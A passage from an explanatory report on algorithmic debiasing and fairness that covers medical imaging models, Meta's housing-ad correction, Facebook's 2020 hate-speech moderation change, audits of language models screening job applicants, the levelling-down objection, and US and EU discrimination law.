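Balancing by sex does not address the cause of the gap, because pacemakers remain linked to disease within each sex. Balancing by pacemaker and disease breaks that link, and performance improved for both groups. However, a classifier that stopped using pacemakers could lose accuracy in a hospital where they were still associated with the disease.

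### Medical foundation models

Developers now also use foundation models, which learn from large collections of images and their accompanying reports. A user can ask such a model about a disease without training a separate classifier. The models' error rates still differ between groups. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), the rate of missed disease differed by around 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms.

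In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six foundation models. They found larger gaps between age groups than by sex or race. All six gave poorly calibrated probabilities, and three put almost every probability close to 50%.

Five of the six models were better at recognising a collapsed lung when the image also showed a chest drain, a common treatment for the condition. Patients with drains are the majority examples. Doctors have usually diagnosed them already, so a debiased model that missed more of them would probably do little harm, whereas patients without drains most need the model to be right.

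Bias can also enter before diagnosis, when hospitals use AI to clean up noisy images from low-dose X-rays or fast MRI scans. US regulators have cleared more than 80 devices that do this. Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, found that this step barely changed overall diagnostic performance, but the gap in error rates between the sexes grew by a median of 24%. The gap was only about five points to begin with, so most increases were a point or two. On CheXpert, the gap between the sexes changed significantly in eight of 36 combinations of disease and reconstruction model, widening each time. The gap between age groups changed significantly in 12 of the combinations, narrowing in eight of them. Two debiasing methods applied to the reconstruction step had little effect.

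### If the law required equal accuracy

A 2024 US rule bars healthcare providers that receive federal funds from using clinical algorithms in ways that discriminate. It remained in force in October 2026, although an executive order has told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects. In *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, Luan, Singh and Dai (2026) use an economic model to study how such rules could affect patients. In the model, a company chooses how accurate its tool is for two groups, and improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor then decides when to use the tool.

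A doctor who is moderately liable for errors that fall mainly on disadvantaged patients consults the tool less often for them. Higher liability gives the company a reason to improve the tool for that group, and doctors can then start using it more for them again. Requiring equal accuracy can make both groups worse off. The company often meets the requirement by substantially lowering accuracy for the advantaged group and only slightly raising it for the other, and doctors who earn money by using the tool may use it when they should not. These results follow from the model's assumptions about costs and payments, and Luan and colleagues do not measure whether real companies or doctors behave this way.

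## What happened in deployed systems

Researchers have studied few bias corrections in everyday use. The best evidence concerns Meta's housing ads, because outside researchers ran the same ads with and without the correction. The correction evened out delivery between racial groups, but advertisers paid more and fewer people saw the ads. In 2020, Facebook deliberately changed its hate-speech moderation to remove fewer attacks on white people, men and Americans, and the main evidence of the effect is a figure from internal documents. Language models that screen job applicants slightly favour Black or female candidates in many recent tests, but training against bias is only a suspected cause.

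### How Meta evens out who sees housing ads

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram choose a target audience, and Meta's algorithms decide who in that audience sees the ad. In June 2022, the US government alleged in court that this process discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics in delivering housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within a week. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, and agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

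For each demographic group, Meta's system compares the group's share of an ad's impressions (showings to a user) with its share of all the ad impressions that the target audience received in the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares, which equals the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the shares match. If men and women each usually receive half of the audience's ad impressions, but 40% of an ad's impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is 10%. Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race.

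Meta shifts impressions by changing the ad's bid in the auction that determines which ad a user sees. Suppose a housing ad's bid is worth 10 points and its quality score adds 2, while a rival ad totals 14. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the housing ad's total from 12 to 15, so it wins. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model decides when to adjust the bid. The model receives a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the ad's current gaps, but not the user's race or gender.

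Timmaraju and colleagues at Meta ran a two-week test in which a version that could only raise bids cut the share of ads over the 10% limit by 54% for gender and 30% for race. A version that could also lower bids cut it by 76% for gender and 54% for race. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the ad less likely to reach people in groups that already saw it often.

### An outside test of the correction

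Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system as ordinary advertisers, without access to Meta's data. They ran each ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and once without the label. None of the ads was for housing, because Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label. They expected Meta to show one of the six ads, for a hair product, mostly to Black women, and another, for golf, mostly to white men.

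Each audience had 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. With six ads, three audiences and separate tests for race and gender, there were 36 pairs.

The correction did what the settlement required. It reduced racial variance from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested race, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the correction. The corrected ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%.

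Because the two ads in each pair were otherwise identical, the correction is the likely cause of these differences. But competition from other advertisers may also have differed, because Imana and colleagues showed the two versions to separate audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. They also had to estimate the target shares from the corrected ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target but doesn't affect the figures for cost and reach.

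For the hair-product ad, Imana and colleagues also reported how many people in each group saw it. In four of six comparisons, the correction reduced the number in both groups. In another, one group lost a lot of exposure without a matching gain for the other. The better-served groups were Black users and women, so their losses were not losses to a social majority.

### How levelling down can meet the target

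The settlement measures only each group's share of impressions, so Meta can meet its target by showing an ad less often to the better-served group.

| | Shown to women | Shown to men | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Levelling down | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |
| Total held constant | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |

Levelling down removes the variance without showing the ad to any more men. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes simulations of this problem. Imana and colleagues summarise the result as a risk of levelling down unless the rules also prevent total impressions from falling, and they recommend that Meta add such a constraint. In the example, the constraint redistributes impressions instead, so women lose 100 and men gain 100.

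Holding total impressions constant would not guarantee that more people see the ad. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no gender variance. The target also counts every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% received 79% of the impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could leave most impressions uncorrected and still meet its target for race, although Imana and colleagues do not show that it does.

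Correcting the bias does not have to cost this much. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally between four campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did with the same budget. They compared it only with the corrected ads, so the better-served group could still have lost exposure compared with no correction. Meta would also have to split the budget itself, because US advertisers cannot target housing, job or credit ads by demographic group, as *Into the Unknown* (2026) notes.

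The voluntary extension to job and credit ads, which the settlement's targets do not cover, had little effect on the one ad tested. About 43–44% of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black when it was labeled a housing ad, compared with 55–60% when it was labeled a job or credit ad and 60–65% when it had no label.

The settlement put Meta under court oversight until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. A month before that date, Meta's *Special Ad Categories* still required advertisers to label these ads.

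### Facebook's change to hate-speech moderation

Until late 2020, Facebook's moderation system gave an insult the same weight whichever racial group it attacked. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, reported from internal documents that the company's software would no longer automatically delete contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Facebook still classed these comments as hate speech, and users could still report them. The change cut deletions by about 10,000 a day.

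A spokeswoman said that hate speech against under-represented groups can be the most harmful, so the company had focused its technology on the speech that users and experts considered most serious. The old system had also deleted harmless posts by people of colour. People who describe racism often mention white people, and the software misclassified such posts as attacks, much as toxicity classifiers wrongly flag text that contains identity words. Some Black users wrote "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid deletion.

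The system was also missing much of the abuse that users found worst. In a survey described in a 2021 Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, more than 10,000 users rated 75 examples of hate speech, and almost all of the ten they rated worst attacked minority groups. According to an estimate in an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of hate-speech removals were for contempt, disgust or claims of inferiority aimed at white people and men, although the period it covered is unclear.

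The change led to complaints of unequal protection, because the software could now delete an insult to Black people but leave up the same insult to white people. Fox Business covered it under the headline "Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech." Some executives had similar doubts about a broader plan to have the software automatically delete hate speech only against Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQIA and mixed-race people. According to the Press Herald, they feared it would "tilt the scales" by protecting some vulnerable groups over others. They rejected most of the plan in February 2020 but approved the change for white people, men and Americans. A company spokesman later said the full plan would have reduced automatic removals of other hate speech, such as claims that women are inferior.

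Civil rights groups argued that the old system was the unequal one, because it gave white users more protection in practice. Neutral rules had produced odd results before. Smith reported in *Facebook comments like ‘white men are stupid’* (2020) that Facebook's 2017 rules protected white men but not Black children, because race and sex were protected traits and being a child was not. The two complaints rest on different standards, equal treatment under the rules and equal protection in practice.

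The figure of 10,000 combines insults that now stayed online with harmless posts that the software would have deleted by mistake, so it does not show how much anyone gained or lost. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook published no accuracy figures for its hate-speech software and did not track whether the software removed some groups' posts more often. Some Black users said that removals of their posts had increased even as the project began.

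In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for all groups. The new rules explicitly allow users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation (Schneider, *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, 2025). They let users call ethnic groups "filth", according to Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025). Meta also began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations, so it now treats many attacks on other groups much as the 2020 change treated attacks on white people. It is unclear whether the 2020 ranking of groups survived.

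Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that enforcement mistakes in the US fell by half while violating content remained about as rare as before in most categories. Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The digital rights group SMEX warns that Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms, because a looser rule reduces the number of violations even if users post the same things.

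### Language models that screen job applicants

Auditors test hiring software by submitting applications that are identical except for a name that suggests a particular race or sex. Any consistent gap in the software's answers is therefore a response to the name. These audits use invented applicants, so they do not show how real employers used the answers.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models on about 6,000 real US job postings. They created 24,024 pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and sex, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. Each model judged one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. They used similar pairs to test for preferences by sex. The table shows some of the differences in the share of applicants who received a "yes".

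| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points for white names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.8 points for women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that favoured white applicants or men. Its racial gap was slightly larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large US employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps were small enough that they could be due to chance, given how many models Gao and colleagues tested. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for sex favoured women.

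The largest racial gap, 3.0 points, came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. It approved only the Black-named applicant in about 2,180 pairs and only the white-named applicant in about 1,460. In the other 85% of pairs, it made the same decision for both applicants.

### Where the audits disagree

Other audits also find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's study of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. In another audit, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. The direction of the bias may still depend on how the prompt frames the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

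The results for race are less consistent. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an audit by An and colleagues of more than 360,000 randomised resumes, in which models including GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. It also cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan, in which white names won 85% of comparisons and Black men were at the greatest disadvantage. That audit tested software that retrieves resumes by comparing numerical representations of text, rather than by asking a model for a decision.

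Gao and colleagues' finding could be partly consistent with An and colleagues'. If a model favoured Black women by four points and disadvantaged Black men by two, it would favour Black applicants by one point on average, given equal numbers of men and women. An overall preference for Black names therefore does not show that Black men benefit.

Small gaps can also depend on the test's design. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and candidate order affected the results about as much as demographic differences did. Gao and colleagues avoided order effects by presenting one applicant at a time, but they used a single prompt, and models are sensitive to wording.

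### Is training against bias the cause?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour, after it has learned from large amounts of text, first turned a preference for white names into one for Black names and then moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account. The gap was 2.1 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.6 points in favour of Black names in GPT-4o mini, and there was no gap in GPT-5.4 mini. But these models also differ in size, training data and design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one change. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favoured women but had no clear racial preference, which is hard to explain if a single kind of training shifts both racial and gender preferences.

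*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes combined biases of race and sex as resistant to current safety training, which suggests that the training fails to remove some preferences rather than causing them. To test the cause directly, researchers would need to compare copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained against bias. Even if that training did cause a preference, the developers may not have wanted it. Facebook's documents record a decision to treat attacks on different groups differently, whereas a hiring model could favour Black or female applicants because its developers overcorrected by accident.

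## When a loss to the majority counts as discrimination

People who warn that debiasing causes "reverse discrimination" may mean that the majority's error rate rises, that it ends up higher than the minority's, or that a system treats individuals differently because of their group. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

### Loss, reversal and different treatment

Suppose a skin-cancer classifier relies on the pen marks that doctors draw around suspicious moles, and doctors draw them more often on patients in group A. The developers crop the marks out of every photograph. Group A's error rate rises from 3% to 7%, and group B's falls from 40% to 15%. Group A still has the lower error rate, and the classifier applies the same rule to everyone without taking group membership as an input.

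The group with the higher error rate can change even when neither group's error rate rises. In the face recognition experiment on the Adience photographs, adjusting the scores lowered the false non-match rate for both genders, but it fell more for men, who went from a higher rate than women to a lower one. The method used no gender labels.

Treating people differently need not harm anyone. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) note in *The Neutrality Fallacy* that heart disease can present differently in women, so a model may predict it better if it knows the patient's sex. Suppose adding sex as an input lowers women's error rate from 20% to 14% and leaves men's at 10%. The model may give a man and a woman with the same symptoms different answers, but men have lost no accuracy.

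| Example | Better-served group's error | Other group's error | The claim that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen marks removed | 3% → 7% | 40% → 15% | Loss |
| Face scores adjusted | 38.4% → 28.2% | 51.3% → 26.0% | Reversal |
| Sex added to a heart model | 10% → 10% | 20% → 14% | Different treatment |

Jeon and colleagues base their warning about reverse discrimination only on the fact that their debiased models make more mistakes on majority examples. In 2020, Facebook decided to stop automatically deleting contempt for white people, men and Americans. That decision treated comments differently according to whom they attacked, whatever it did to error rates. An accuracy table can show a loss or a reversal, but not whether a system treated anyone differently because of their group.

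### Gaps with a legitimate explanation

Equalising outcomes can itself be unfair if the original gap had a legitimate cause. Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders (2013) make this argument in *Quantifying Explainable Discrimination and Removing Illegal Discrimination in Automated Decision Making*, using the example of men and women who work different hours.

Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 women and pays everyone €20 an hour. Eighty men work 40 hours a week and 20 men work 20 hours. Forty women work 40 hours and 60 women work 20 hours. Men earn €720 a week on average and women €560. If the employer closes the €160 gap by taking €80 a week from every man and giving €80 to every woman, both groups average €640, but hourly pay is no longer equal.

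| Weekly hours | Men's hourly pay | Women's hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | €18 | €22 |
| 20 | €16 | €24 |

Kamiran and colleagues therefore split the total gap into an explained part and an unexplained part, and they aim to remove only the unexplained part. They write the formula for yes-or-no decisions, but it works the same way for average pay:

explained gap = Σ_*h* *w*(*h*) × [P(*h* | men) − P(*h* | women)]

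Here P(*h* | men) is the share of men who work *h* hours, and *w*(*h*) is the midpoint between the average pay of men and of women who work those hours. The unexplained gap is the rest of the total gap.

If the employer pays women only €18 an hour, their weekly average drops to €504 and the total gap grows to €216. The midpoints between men's and women's weekly pay are €760 for 40 hours and €380 for 20 hours, so the explained gap is 760 × (0.8 − 0.4) + 380 × (0.2 − 0.6) = €152. The other €64 is unexplained. Paying everyone €19 an hour removes only the unexplained €64. Men's average falls to €684, women's rises to €532, and the remaining €152 comes from the difference in hours.

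Men lose an average of €36 a week from this correction, but no man earns less per hour than a woman. Closing the whole €216 gap would have overcorrected.

The formula does not show whether hours are a fair explanation. If the employer refuses women full-time shifts, the "explained" gap also contains discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give a similar example from European law, where differences in education might justify a selection procedure even if past discrimination partly caused them. By contrast, they say an employer who sets new salaries by past salary could be indirectly discriminating against women, because past pay reflects the gender pay gap.

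### The levelling-down objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses an objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If some people are blind and others can see, blinding the sighted would remove the inequality but help nobody. Anyone who holds the view has to accept that this would be better in at least one way. Many people find that absurd and reject the view.

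In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) apply the objection to constraints that require equal error rates. They object when such a constraint makes the advantaged group worse off without benefiting anyone else.

Suppose a screening tool finds 90% of cancers in group A and 60% in group B. The developer lowers group B's threshold until the tool finds 75%, which also causes more false alarms. To make the two rates equal, the developer then raises group A's threshold until the tool finds only 75% there too. Among 1,000 people with cancer in group A, the tool now misses 150 more. Group A gets fewer false alarms, but nobody in group B benefits from the second change. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting minimum rates instead. A minimum of 75% for every group would have let group A stay at 90%.

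Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell call the usual practice "strict egalitarianism by default". Most fairness measures record only the gap between groups, so developers who optimise them act as if equality were all that mattered, often without having decided that it is. The experiments on CelebA and chest X-rays, where fairness penalties made every group worse off, suggest that the problem is practical as well as theoretical.

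Other theories of justice also count against levelling down. Prioritarians give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but levelling down benefits nobody. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, but levelling down lifts nobody to that level. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that needlessly harming one group shows a lack of equal concern and can weaken solidarity between groups.

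One egalitarian reply is that equality is only one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still wrong overall. This answers Parfit, but it does not justify an equal-error constraint, which gives no weight to the other values. A method that adds an ordinary loss to the constraint does weigh accuracy against equality, but the developer then has to justify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in equality.

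Larry Temkin, in *Inequality* (1993), questions the objection's assumption that an outcome cannot be worse in any respect unless it is worse for somebody. If the cruellest people ended up happier than the kindest, many would think that bad in some respect, even if a fairer arrangement would make nobody happier. Perhaps inequality is bad in the same impersonal way. Even so, a patient whose cancer was missed could reasonably ask how much an impersonal good should count against their health.

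A more practical reply is that some losses only look like levelling down. If ten jobs are available and a screening tool overrates men, lowering men's scores raises women's chances. Mittelstadt and colleagues would not count that as levelling down, because one group's loss produces the other's gain. Their objection is strongest where one person's good result doesn't reduce anyone else's chances, as in medical diagnosis.

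Equality requirements might also push a company to improve results for a neglected group, but Luan and colleagues' economic model of diagnostic tools predicts that companies would often lower accuracy for the advantaged group instead.

### Losing an advantage that nobody earned

Some people argue that a majority is not wronged when it loses an advantage it should never have had. Weerts and colleagues describe recruiters who more readily see ambition and self-confidence in men. A model trained on the recruiters' past decisions copies their prejudice and gives men an unfair advantage unless it is corrected. A man who loses a job offer after the correction has lost an offer he owed to biased records. The men whose pay fell from €20 to €19 an hour are in a similar position if their higher rate depended on underpaying women.

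The argument is strongest where the labels are wrong and people compete for the same thing, and much weaker in diagnosis. A classifier may work best for young patients only because hospitals collected more of their images. That is luck rather than merit, but a young patient still has a claim to a correct diagnosis, however well the classifier serves others. Likewise, someone whose harmless comment a platform deletes had a claim to a correct decision, even if the old classifier was right about the comment partly because it mentioned no identity group.

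An unearned advantage therefore justifies a loss to the majority only if the advantage came at someone else's expense or rested on a mistake. The Waterbirds dataset does not meet this condition, because a classifier that recognises a landbird by its background still gives the correct answer, though for a bad reason.

### Group-blind classifiers that still treat groups differently

Many debiasing methods use group labels during training but produce a classifier that does not take group membership as an input. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show why these methods often still treat groups differently, at least when the aim is to equalise the rates at which groups get a favourable decision.

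Other features can reveal a person's group. Let *x* be those features and *z* the group. If some function *g* recovers the group exactly, so that *z* = *g*(*x*), any rule *f*(*x*, *z*) can be written as *f*(*x*, *g*(*x*)), which makes identical decisions without receiving the group as an input. Training will tend to find such a rule, because the most accurate way to reach a given ratio of selection rates is to set a separate threshold for each group, as Lipton and colleagues prove. Narrowing the gap loses the least accuracy when the rule accepts the rejected members of the disadvantaged group with the best prospects and rejects the accepted members of the advantaged group with the weakest.

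If the features only partly reveal the group, the classifier favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated an employer who had hired purely on experience. Men averaged 11 years and women five, and women had longer hair. A group-blind classifier trained to equalise hiring rates almost did so, by rewarding long hair. It turned down several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and hired some long-haired men whom the employer would have rejected.

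Four invented applicants from a larger pool show how this changes the order within each group. The experience rule requires 10 years of experience. The group-blind rule adds half the applicant's hair length in centimetres to their years of experience and requires a total of 16. The rule in the last column requires five years of experience for women and 12 for men.

| Applicant | Experience only | Group-blind rule | Separate thresholds |
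|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 13 years, 4 cm hair | Hired | Rejected | Hired |
| Woman, 5 years, 24 cm hair | Rejected | Hired | Hired |
| Man, 14 years, 6 cm hair | Hired | Hired | Hired |
| Man, 6 years, 24 cm hair | Rejected | Hired | Rejected |

Under the group-blind rule, the less experienced woman gets the job instead of the more experienced one. Separate thresholds never reorder people within a group, but they openly set different standards for men and women.

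Lipton and colleagues found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at almost equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The remaining features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. In the test half of the data, the group-blind method, which was meant to help women, changed 43 decisions from admission to rejection, and five of those applicants were women.

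The group-blind method was also less effective than separate thresholds. Without any correction, women's predicted admission rate was 71.4% of men's. The group-blind method could raise this to 77.6% at most. Separate thresholds raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to almost 100% with an accuracy loss of less than 1%.

Group-blind corrections can also reinforce the pattern they are meant to correct. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method would favour applicants in fields that women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. It would therefore disadvantage women who enter male-dominated fields.

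The proofs cover equal selection rates and do not extend directly to other goals, such as equal true positive rates. Group DRO and reweighting also use group labels only in training, but they aim to reduce errors, not equalise selection, so Lipton and colleagues' result does not show that they reorder people in this way.

### United States law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact arises when a neutral-looking practice, such as a test, disadvantages one group without adequate justification. In a disparate impact case, a worker traditionally had to show that a specific policy caused a significant statistical gap. The employer could answer that the policy served a legitimate business purpose, and the worker could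 still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

The two prohibitions can conflict. An employer who adjusts a classifier to avoid a disparate impact on Black applicants might commit disparate treatment against white ones. The Supreme Court faced such a conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion test for firefighters because using them would have meant promoting no Black firefighters. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked a strong basis in evidence to believe the test would make it liable for disparate impact. Lipton and colleagues note that methods that build group information into training fit the ruling better than throwing out results afterwards, because they resemble designing a fair test in advance.

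Ho and Xiang argue in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts would probably treat most fairness methods as affirmative action. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, the Supreme Court rejected a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. Setting different credit-score cutoffs for white and Black borrowers has the same effect as awarding points. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also bans adjusting employment test scores by race. Ho and Xiang mainly analyse the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, which binds government bodies, but they note that much of the case law on private employers and lenders is similar.

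Greater accuracy may not be a defence against a discrimination claim. In *Craig v. Boren*, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that set a higher drinking age for men, although police had arrested 2% of young men and only 0.18% of young women for driving under the influence. The Court also barred pension plans from charging women more because they live longer on average. Neither case concerned medicine, but both rulings count against the argument that a model, such as one for heart disease, may use group membership because it improves predictions.

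Ho and Xiang also do not think that using race only in training would be a reliable defence, because such methods can amount to disparate treatment in practice. Weerts and colleagues, however, cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that oversampling a minority in the training data removes bias from an unfair process and should not raise legal concerns. The two views differ on whether legality should depend on how the developer built the classifier or only on how it decides about individuals.

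Ho and Xiang propose a solution from government contracting cases, where courts have allowed explicit race-based remedies if the public body had strong evidence of its own past discrimination. The size of the remedy must match the harm that body is responsible for. By this reasoning, the employer in the pay example could justify correcting the €64 gap it caused, but not the whole €216. Ho and Xiang wrote before the US Supreme Court struck down affirmative action in college admissions in 2023, a ruling that makes explicit use of race harder to defend.

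On June 5, 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* that majority plaintiffs who claim disparate treatment under Title VII must meet the same standard of proof as everyone else. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that a state agency had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation, and had given both jobs to gay colleagues. Lower courts dismissed her case because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority, which they required only of majority plaintiffs. The Court rejected this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual".

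The ruling means that a white or male applicant who alleges different treatment by a debiased hiring classifier must meet the same standard of proof as any other applicant. The applicant still needs evidence of intentional discrimination, and a rise in the majority's error rate would not normally be enough by itself. The ruling did not concern an algorithm, and it did not decide whether the agency had discriminated against Ames.

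Disparate-impact law is less settled. Six weeks before *Ames*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). According to the order, disparate-impact liability pushes employers into racial balancing and so violates the Constitution. The order directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review existing investigations and court settlements. It did not repeal the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, which only Congress or the courts can remove.

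Federal agencies went further in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the employment regulator's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In its view, employers are liable only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. The Education Department dropped its own disparate-impact rule in July (ABC News, 2026, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and the employment regulator has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

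Critics dispute the claim that disparate-impact law requires racial balancing. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the employment regulator, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law tests whether a screening tool measures what the job requires, and that it protects qualified workers of all backgrounds. On this reading, a white applicant could also use the law to challenge a classifier that screened out white applicants for reasons unrelated to the job.

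The Supreme Court may soon address part of the question. In October it agreed to hear a challenge from parents in Montgomery County, Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). The school district's new admissions rules for selective schools consider poverty in applicants' current schools but don't mention race. The share of Asian American students fell, and the parents say that the district intended this. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were still over-represented relative to the applicant pool.

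In the terms used above, the lower courts found a loss but no reversal, and held that a loss was not enough. The justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminated against it. A ruling for the parents could make group-blind debiasing easier to challenge, since the better-served group often loses accuracy but remains ahead. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the case could also affect employment law.

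The Harvard Law Review's comment on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) predicts a wider confrontation. It cites Justice Scalia's 2009 warning that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate-impact law is compatible with equal protection.

### European Union law

EU law similarly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. It also allows, but generally does not require, member states to take positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic.

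The Court of Justice of the European Union accepts outreach and training more readily than preferences in hiring. Weerts and colleagues describe the main cases:

- In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred an equally qualified woman where women were under-represented.
- In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar preference because the employer still assessed each candidate individually, and reasons specific to a male candidate could tip the balance in his favour.
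- In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university policy that allowed a sufficiently qualified woman to beat a better-qualified man.
- In *Badeck*, it allowed minimum percentages of women linked to their share of graduates, provided that selection was not automatic.

A threshold that differs by group would often fail these tests. Suppose a hiring model gives a woman 0.90 and a man 0.92, and the employer lowers the threshold from 0.93 to 0.90 for women only. The man is rejected despite his higher score, much as in *Abrahamsson*. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a narrower rule might pass if it treated scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal and preferred the under-represented group only in those cases. A person would also need the power to override the preference in individual cases, so a fully automatic correction would probably fail.

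Constraints on error rates can also work like hidden quotas. When groups differ in the share of members who are qualified (or, in medicine, ill), equalising their error rates means treating some people differently even though they have the same score.

However, Weerts and colleagues argue that much debiasing is not positive action, because calling it that assumes the original system was neutral. A model that predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs will underestimate the needs of people who have had less access to care. Correcting the prediction avoids discrimination without favoring anyone. They take the same view of correcting a model that is less accurate for one group, provided the correction does not harm others in a discriminatory way. Oversampling, for example, involves no real preference if it helps the worse-served group without hurting the other.

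This argument depends on evidence that the data or the model is biased. If the labels are biased, that evidence has to come from outside the data. An employer who simply equalises selection rates could overcorrect and end up taking positive action. Weerts and colleagues prefer to replace the faulty target, for example by predicting a direct measure of health instead of healthcare costs.

A Dutch study, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), concludes that fairness measures can be part of a legal assessment but cannot by themselves prove or prevent discrimination.

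### Rulings on debiased systems

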